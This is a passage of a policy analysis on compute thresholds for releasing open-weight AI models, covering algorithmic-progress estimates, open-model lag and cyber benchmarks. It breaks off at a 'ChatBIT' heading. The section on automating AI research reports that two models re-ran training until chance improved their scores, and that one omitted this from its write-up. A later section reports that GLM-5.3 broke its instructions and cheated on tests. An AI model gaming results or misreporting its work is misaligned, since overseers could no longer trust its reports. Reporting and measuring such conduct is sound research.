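where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With every model on the same scale, they estimated a yearly fall of 6×. This depends heavily on how much capability extra compute buys, which they worked out from only 12 models in three Llama families.

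A more direct method is to pick a capability level, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before it, and draw a trend line through those models. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability by an average of ten benchmarks. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16× a year across capability levels, and by a weighted average of about 60× a year. Scher had helped write MIRI's draft treaty, published a month earlier, which assumed 3× a year.

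These trend lines often rest on a few models, and one implies that the training compute required falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. The estimated rate is also pushed up because developers now train more deliberately for popular benchmarks, and because newer models reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with more compute on each question.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led the first two studies, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI and estimated that compute requirements fall about 10× a year. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that several methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence.

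| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model, benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Direct comparison, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60×, with 20× as a best guess | 2× to 200× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

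### How wrong the statistical estimates could be

The statistical approach has to separate what extra compute did from what the passing years did. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can fail, using a simplified version with data only:

ln L = a − β ln D − γt

Here L is the model's error, D is the amount of training data, t is the year and a is a constant. One more year reduces the error as much as multiplying the data by g = e^(γ/β), so g is the yearly rate of progress.

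The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year, which is false. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data because they can beat their competitors without more, models with little data will look surprisingly good, the fitted β will be too small, and g will be too large. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also collect the most data, g will be too small instead. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first situation and 16.5% in the second.

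Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the logarithm of g is nine times too large, and compute requirements fall by a factor of about 1.13 a year instead of 3. A fall from 3 × 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would then take 47 years. Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first estimate, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons, including model size. Anson Ho concedes that the criticism may be devastating.

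It is less of a problem for direct comparisons like Scher's, which don't need β. If a later model matches an earlier one with a tenth of the compute, the requirement has fallen tenfold, whatever the reason. But the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed, in which case some of the measured progress is only the removal of waste.

### When a capability falls under the line

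If a capability takes C FLOP today, the threshold is T, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the capability comes under the threshold after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

years. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so for a 10^22 line C/T is 300. The table gives the number of years for that model and three possible lines.

| Yearly fall | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
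| 2× | 1.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 10× | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 20× | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 60× | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The compute needed to match it would fall below 10^22 FLOP in early 2030 if it drops 3× a year, in mid-2027 at 10×, in November 2026 at 20× and in May 2026 at 60×. People can already test the two highest rates. If they hold down to 10^22 FLOP, somebody should be able to match DeepSeek-V3 with, for instance, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens.

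Whether a fixed release threshold still works will depend on the capability being checked. The smallest model distilled from R1, for example, did well on competition mathematics but barely beat guessing on graduate-level science. A threshold could fail for school mathematics years before it fails for practical virology.

The formula also assumes a constant g, but prices for using models, a separate measure, suggest that this is too simple. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year overall, with roughly 3× of that due to better algorithms. But on a science benchmark, prices fell by 31× a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7× for the lowest. The training compute needed for a capability may also fall fast soon after the capability first appears and more slowly later. If so, the table is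 about right for a threshold just below the frontier and too pessimistic for one far below it.

### Checking the rates against pairs of models

Comparing individual models gives rates from under 2× a year to absurdly high ones.

| Earlier and later model | Time between them | Change | Implied yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and nanochat | 7 years | About 40 times less compute for the same score | 1.7× |
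| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 5 years | Same compute, much higher score | 2× to 5× |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 months | About 10 times less compute, higher scores | 40× |
| Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 1 month | About 5 times less compute, similar scores | 240 million× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, compares the cost of training GPT-2 with that of nanochat, a small open project. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of training operations, by a combined factor of 40.

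The second and fourth pairs come from Epoch AI. Grok 4 probably used a lot of compute inefficiently, since GPT-5 came out about a month later and the field is very unlikely to have improved fivefold in that time.

The Qwen pair, which Scher used as a check, is harder to dismiss because both models come from one company that was near the frontier of efficiency when it released each one. Only the newer model reasons before answering, but even the two base models scored about the same. However, the newer model writes so many more tokens that it costs more to use. It also had stronger models to learn from, which GPT-2's successors mostly lacked in the early years.

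The recent pairs show compute requirements falling faster. Part of the acceleration is probably real, since distillation and reinforcement learning only became common in this period. But short intervals also exaggerate chance differences, and people tend to pick striking pairs. Anson Ho's 10× looks like a reasonable middle figure for models of 10^23 FLOP and above.

### Gains that grow with scale

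The main evidence that small models improve more slowly comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023, rather than inferring progress from past models. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested inventions reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate savings. With generous allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed under 100, far below the 22,000 in the older study.

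Gundlach and colleagues then measured how the efficiency gain changes with the size of the training run by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. In the first version of the paper, as reported by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 times at two fixed levels of accuracy. If the trend extends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, the total efficiency gain is about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the move to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data.

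A developer whose budget kept growing saw efficiency improve by about 2.1× a year, while one who stayed at a very small budget saw at most about 1.5×. Much of the apparent progress from new inventions came from two old ones, whose benefit grew with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a fixed cap on training would hold for longer than a 3× yearly fall in compute requirements implies, and that the draft treaty's limits on research would be less necessary.

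This supports a fixed line, but less than it first appears to. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the full 3,360-fold saving for runs of about 10^22 FLOP, so a developer working just under MIRI's line already gets most of the benefit of transformers. The better argument for a fixed line is that further progress at 10^22 FLOP has to come from new inventions, better data or post-training. Every developer has already made both of the big changes, and neither can deliver its gains a second time at that scale.

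Gundlach and colleagues point out that a cap on training would slow the discovery of inventions that help only at scale, because these are hard to notice in small experiments. A rule that limits only publication would let closed laboratories keep scaling up and finding them. Some will improve a model trained with 10^27 FLOP much more than one trained with 10^22, which would widen the gap between the tiers. But a small model could recover part of the difference by distillation.

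The experiments have serious limits. The largest transformers had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments measured only how well models predict text and left out post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also needs scale, but says the evidence is inconclusive. But scale can't be the whole explanation. Anson Ho observes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

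### Better data

Better data clearly helps small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

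But the two together came to only 1.57× a year. At that rate, it would take 12.6 years for the compute needed to train a model with DeepSeek-V3's capabilities to fall below 10^22 FLOP. Patel and Han also think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have no capacity to spare for poor text, so their result may not carry over to larger ones.

Their experiment left out synthetic data, including text written by stronger models. This may explain most of the difference between 1.57× and the much higher rates in recent comparisons. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's performance for about 3% of the compute. Such comparisons usually count only the compute used to train the student model. A regulator who counts compute this way will record a large fall in the requirement, but that fall depends on somebody having trained the larger model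 first.

How quickly a fixed threshold fails therefore depends partly on whether stronger models keep supplying training data. If they do, compute requirements could plausibly keep falling 10× a year for some time. If the laboratories withheld their outputs, and the open models already available as teachers went out of date, the rate for new small models might drop towards the 1.5× to 2× found in the small-scale experiments. No one has tested this directly, but repeating Patel and Han's experiment at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, with and without model-written text, could do so.

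### Whether AI systems will speed up the decline

If AI systems did most of AI research, past rates would be a poor guide. Doubling the pace of research would turn 10× a year into 100× a year and cut the 2.5 years in the table to about 1.2.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an October test of this. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

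Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing, and Sol left it out of its write-up. Human researchers would therefore have to check everything, which would remove much of the saving. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that apparently remembered the human paper from its training, scored highest but still fell short of the original result.

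This is good evidence that models of mid-2026 could not reliably invent training methods alone. But it covers only one method, and AI can speed up research without doing all of it. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

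Data work may be the easiest part of AI research to automate. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training text are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Since small models benefit from better text, automating this work would undermine a low release threshold more than inventing methods that need enormous training runs would.

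### The thresholds now in law

Several laws already include compute thresholds that trigger duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. None of these thresholds prohibits a developer from publishing weights.

| Law | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can amend it under Article 51(3) |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A state department recommends updates each year from 2027, and the legislature decides |
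| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The number is in the statute, so changing it would normally take an amendment |

Ansari notes that the European law has no automatic formula for adjusting its threshold. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 created a federal reporting rule based on compute, and the next president revoked the order in January 2025.

These thresholds become outdated just as a release line would. If compute requirements fall 10× a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP falls under the European threshold after one year. At 3× a year, it does so after about two. Yet the main proposal Ansari cites would raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, whose training compute has been doubling about every six months, so a fixed number covers more and more ordinary models.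 A release line meant to withhold a particular capability would have to move down instead. A legislature that used one number for both purposes would face pressure to both raise and lower it.

### Lowering the line over time

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, the threshold could fall at the same rate, from 10^24 FLOP in 2027 to 10^23 in 2028 and 10^22 in 2029. By 2031 it would be 10^20, about the compute used to train AlphaFold, so the rule would start to prevent the open release of narrow scientific models unless it exempted them.

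The schedule also requires a good estimate of how fast compute requirements fall. If a regulator assumes they fall 3× a year and they actually fall 10×, then after three years the threshold will have dropped by a factor of 27 instead of 1,000, leaving it about 37 times too high. If the regulator assumes 10× and the true rate is 3×, the threshold will be about 37 times too low, and developers will have to withhold many harmless models. The regulator can correct the second mistake by raising the threshold, but can't correct the first because openly released models can't be recalled.

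Even if the compute threshold for open release is lowered on a perfect schedule, earlier releases stay in circulation, and outsiders can keep improving them. But if the threshold falls as fast as training methods improve, each new open base model is roughly as capable as the last, and open models advance only through further training of those already released. This has some value for advocates of restriction, provided the threshold starts low enough.

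It is difficult to set a fixed threshold low enough at the start. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, keeping a capability that takes C FLOP today out of the open tier for H years requires a threshold no higher than C/g^H. Keeping DeepSeek-V3's capabilities out for five years from its release would have required a threshold of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP if requirements fell 3× a year. At 10× a year, it would have required 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about what nanochat's $73 run uses. It is hard to believe that such a small run will match DeepSeek-V3 by the end of 2029, which is another reason to doubt that rates near 10× can continue down to that scale.

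If compute requirements did continue to fall, a release rule would no longer be of much use. Sixteen H100s can complete a 10^23 FLOP training run in about six months, at a cost of roughly $140,000. A group with those resources could build a 10^23 FLOP model itself, given the methods and the time, so withholding such a model from release would not deny the group its capability. Lowering the release threshold therefore helps only while the threshold stays above what the excluded groups can afford to train. Below that level, only a limit on training could keep the capability from them.

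## Whether frontier-scale compute is still the binding constraint

The best open-weight models of 2026 can do about what the best closed models could do four to ten months earlier, depending on who tests them and how. Defenders of an open tier find this reassuring because, they argue, open releases spread abilities that already exist, while new and possibly dangerous ones appear first at the few companies that can afford the largest experiments and training runs. A government that supervises those companies would then see the worst risks in advance, even if anyone could download older models. This argument is fairly good on who gets a dangerous capability first, but much weaker on how long everyone else takes to follow, which is what restriction advocates mainly worry about.

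### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the clearest version of the argument. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money spent on training compute. Compute efficiency improves as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

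An improvement like that lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits rich developers as much as poor ones.

Suppose every tenfold increase in useful compute adds 10 points to a model's score. A poor developer spends $10 million and a rich one spends $1 billion. Efficiency then improves tenfold three times in a row.

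| | Poor developer's score | Rich developer's score | Cost of a score of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | $1 billion |
| After one tenfold gain | 70 | 90 | $100 million |
| After two | 80 | 100 | $10 million |
| After three | 90 | 110 | $1 million |

The last column shows the access effect and the two middle columns show the performance effect. After two gains the poor developer matches the rich one's starting score, but by then the rich developer has reached 100. The gap stays at 20 points because the ratio between the two budgets hasn't changed.

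The example assumes that both developers get every improvement at the same time and that scores can rise forever. Pilz and colleagues point out that, in practice, large investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some inventions to themselves, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when scores approach a maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a hundred times more compute would improve them by almost nothing.

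They also note that a leader can publish its weights, which lets others skip the cost of training. That limits how much reassurance anyone can take from their model about open release. The two effects apply to people who train models, but most users of an open tier never train one from scratch.

Both sides can cite Pilz and colleagues, who conclude that oversight of large investors can deal with the most severe risks "at least for a time", but also that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread.

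### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI asks whether laboratories with so much less compute can make up the difference by using it better. To close the gap, a method must help the lower-spending laboratory more than the higher-spending one, because a method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

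Laboratories with less compute could try to invent better methods faster. Scarcity does encourage this, and DeepSeek developed GRPO and other ways of saving compute. A laboratory with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so a laboratory with less of it can test fewer ideas. The rich laboratories also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI observes that many of the most important inventions, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute, and it expects that to continue.

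Copying the leaders' inventions looks more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less compute. Still, even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Ideas and staff also tend to move to the rich laboratories. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to do their own research even when they can copy.

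The remaining option is distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI rates it the most effective of the three and thinks it probably narrows the gap several-fold, but doubts that it can close a tenfold gap.

It concludes overall that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule out a surprise. That seems right about competition, but it doesn't answer the objection to an open tier, because an outsider who never catches up can still get every capability the leader had a year earlier.

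Training figures suggest that the final run is no longer the main expense in developing a model. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by the estimates behind Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25. Their scores on the index, 148 and 150 respectively, are too close to show which model is more capable. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% of peak speed, Kimi K2.5's compute would cost about $8 million on H100s. Many organisations could pay that, but far fewer could also pay for all the experiments Moonshot ran to learn how to use that compute.

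### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of the lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was a little over four months. The lag on a score can't be known until an open model matches it, so this method can't show how long today's frontier will stay out of reach.

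| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Benchmarks with public questions | Best available in 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | Best available in 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
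| CAISI's combined cyber measure | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points on its general index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

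The difference between public and private tests comes from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or fail to filter the test questions out of their training data. Part of the difference may be an artefact of hosting. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. Several of the private tests are also only partly private. But the two sets of benchmarks don't overlap, and on both the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

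The gap may also be wider on long tasks. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on short cyber tasks. But in a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

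All these figures compare release dates, which understates how far open models lag. Lambert notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a model, while Z.ai probably takes days, and considers this the most important reason that Chinese laboratories appear to keep up. If a company tests a model internally for three months and an open model matches it four months after release, the capability existed for seven months before an open model had it.

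How much of a tenfold compute advantage survives in these lags? If a leader has R times as much effective compute as a follower, and both grow by a factor of G each year, then

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

The leaders' training compute has grown about fourfold a year and efficiency has improved by 3× to 10× a year, so G, the annual growth in effective compute, is between 12 and 40. At that rate, a tenfold advantage should produce a lag of 7.5 to 11 months. A four-month lag implies an effective advantage of only 2.3 to 3.4, so copying and distillation would be reducing the advantage by a factor of three or four, which fits Epoch AI's guess. The lag of eight to ten months on private tests implies an advantage of 5 to 22, so the followers' shortcuts might be halving the leaders' advantage or not reducing it at all.

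The calculation is crude and assumes that the followers' budgets grow as fast as the leaders', but it shows why the choice of test matters so much. Compute looks like one constraint among several on public benchmarks, though it may still be nearly the only one on private benchmarks.

### Danger without being first

Restriction advocates can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion, because they think a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models. In the example with two developers, suppose that a model that scores 85 could help someone cause a pandemic. The rich developer passes that score after one efficiency gain and the poor developer after three. By then the lead is still 20 points, but both developers have the capability, and so does anyone else with $10 million.

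Scams and extortion already work this way. Saxe expects attackers to use fine-tuned open models to run long frauds in convincing everyday language, with little human supervision. The existence of a better model elsewhere does not protect the victims.

Being ahead matters when the leader can use its better model to protect people, for example by finding security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues, like Amodei, warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker too heavily for this to work. The "yesterday's abilities" reply is therefore much stronger for computer security than for pandemics.

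A developer's position in the ranking is also a poor guide to how cautious it is. According to Lambert, the spread of a capability depends on the "lowest common denominator" among laboratories. If five companies can build something and one releases it openly, everyone has access to it, even if the other four keep theirs closed.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

The best test of these arguments so far is Fasano and colleagues' comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56 on ExploitBench, where each task is to write a complete exploit of a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

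*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports other results from Fasano and colleagues. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, which Fasano and colleagues interpret as a sign that the newer models have crossed a threshold. A score of 4% is weak evidence of a threshold by itself, but the sessions with human researchers support that interpretation. In one, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3, which found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

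The comparison with a five-month-old model doesn't show how far the frontier had moved. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model, and 9.4% on a harder test, ExploitGym, compared with 44.4%. The ExploitBench figures differ from Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

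In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's cyber index but places it further behind the closed frontier than CAISI does. Axios, by contrast, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai trained the model specifically on such work, so it is probably closer to the frontier in hacking than in other areas. Lambert likewise suspects that it is narrower than its American competitors, and notes that Z.ai's main models work only with text.

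Some of GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer may not detect cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out multistage attacks, but that in separate tests it violated its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. A working exploit is harder to fake, so this probably affects Anthropic's results less than others.

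Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, objects that Anthropic profits from the belief that closed models are safer. The objection is fair, but CAISI's ranking supports the report's main finding, and Z.ai doesn't deny the model's ability. Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to restricted access and, according to Baptista and Chen, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

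Both sides of the argument about compute can cite this case. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, as defenders of open release would predict. But it could also do most of what Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, so restricted access kept that level of ability from the public for only about five months. Whether that was long enough depends on how many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing had been fixed by then.

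The case is much weaker evidence about a low open tier. GLM-5.3 has around 750 billion parameters, needs data-centre hardware and was not built by a small group. A much earlier model in the series, GLM-4.7, had already taken 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, over four times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. If models of that kind keep shrinking, as Lambert expects, a compute limit will have to be quite low to exclude them.

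### Many small clusters instead of a large one

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text, then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, that means moving 64 gigabytes at every step. The links inside a data centre can do this quickly, but an internet connection of one gigabit per second would take about eight and a half minutes, while the computation for the step might take five seconds.

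Distributed training can work over slow connections if each site trains alone for several hundred steps before the sites average their results. Five hundred steps of five seconds take about 42 minutes, so an exchange of eight and a half minutes adds only about a fifth to the training time. Compressing the updates the sites exchange reduces the delay further. The averaged model may learn slightly less from each step.

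Spreading training across separate clusters doesn't reduce the total compute required. A cluster of sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Matching GPT-5's estimated compute within a year would take about 330 such clusters, or 5,300 chips, and cost over $90 million before any losses from the slow links between clusters. Matching Kimi K2.5's would take 29 clusters and $8 million, which a coalition of universities could manage.

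Distributed training helps people who can pay for the chips but can't put them in one place, and groups whose members can each contribute a little. A government trying to hide a training run can't put its chips in one place, which is why MIRI tightened its definition of a cluster. For everyone else, training a frontier model remains expensive even when the chips are spread across many sites, and the method mainly helps coalitions reach older capabilities. Distributed training therefore makes a treaty on training harder to enforce, but it doesn't do much to help a small group overtake other developers.

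### Spending more when running a model

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer or try again. This favours open models that are cheap to run. By AISI's estimates, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 attempts with V4-Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus.

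Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and the user can recognise a success. In computer security the user often can, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Recognising a success is harder in biology, where checking an attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

For large projects, running costs again favour the companies with the most compute. Sixteen H100s can hold one copy of a leading open model, while a company with 100,000 H100s could run over 6,000 copies. Epoch AI expects this to matter most in AI research, where frontier companies can use more and better models to develop the next ones. In April it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, frontier companies could extend their lead even if the ratio of their compute to others' stayed the same.

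An outsider with an open model and a modest budget could therefore attempt an attack that needs a few thousand dollars of computing, but not a research programme that needs thousands of copies of the model running for months. Barnett fears that a released model could speed up dangerous AI development by itself. That would take a research programme of this kind, so limited access to chips is a bigger obstacle to it than to cybercrime.

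### The American rule on remote access

Export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best American chips, but many could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A United States rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), advanced AI chips now require a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

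Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If that is accurate, compute still constrains one of the strongest open developers. Releasing every twelve months instead of every six would add about three months to the average age of Moonshot's latest model. The effect on open models as a whole would be smaller if other developers filled the gaps, and larger if they all lost access together.

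The formula for the lag gives a rough upper bound on what chip controls could achieve. Each further tenfold widening of the compute gap adds 7.5 to 11 months to the lag. One such widening would be a major success, but open models would still reach today's frontier within about two years. To delay them longer, the gap would have to keep growing every year.

Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. American companies are building data centres with millions of GPUs, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. But smuggled chips and eventually Chinese ones could replace some of the rented chips, and past shortages have pushed Chinese laboratories to become more efficient.

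The rule also affects only one source of open models. Meta and OpenAI have published weights and can buy as many chips as they can afford. Companies also change their minds about openness. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1. How far the best open model lags behind the frontier depends on these decisions as well as on compute. A single American company could close the gap by publishing its best model.

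### Results that would favour each side

The chip rule is close to an experiment on this question. If Chinese laboratories lose much of their compute and their lag on private tests grows past a year during 2027, frontier-scale compute is still the binding constraint, and supervising a few large companies will remain worthwhile for some time. If the compute gap clearly widens but the lag doesn't change, the laboratories have found substitutes for compute, and the case for relying on the frontier's lead becomes much weaker. Private tests and long tasks are better measures of the lag than public benchmarks, which a laboratory short of compute can still train for.

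Neither result would settle the argument about absolute capability. That depends on the smallest training run that can produce a given dangerous ability, and how fast that minimum falls. Large open models went from 0% to 4% on Anthropic's hardest exploitation tasks between June and August 2026. If models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP reach 4% by 2028, restriction advocates will be right that a low open tier soon gains the abilities the closed tier was meant to withhold. If these smaller models still score zero in 2030, when much larger models solve most of the tasks, a low open tier will have proved fairly safe in this respect, even with outsiders free to improve its models.

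Researchers could start measuring this now by adding those hundred tasks to a fine-tuning experiment on base models trained with different amounts of compute. Most published lag figures cover only the strongest open models, which a low tier would exclude anyway.

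## Open models in rival states' military and frontier programmes

Chinese military researchers and contractors have built on open-weight models since at least 2023, using both American and Chinese models at first and mainly Chinese ones since early 2025. Public documents show plenty of interest and some sales, but contain hardly any reliable evidence of how well the systems work. Chinese developers soon had models that could do the same jobs as the American ones, so the documents also don't show that American releases made much difference to the Chinese military. Countries without such developers have more to gain from open models, and the best ones they can download now come from China.

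A state's armed forces can adapt an open model for a task, for which they need the weights. Its AI developers can also study the model to learn how to train better ones, and for that a good technical paper may be almost as useful as the weights.

### ChatBIT

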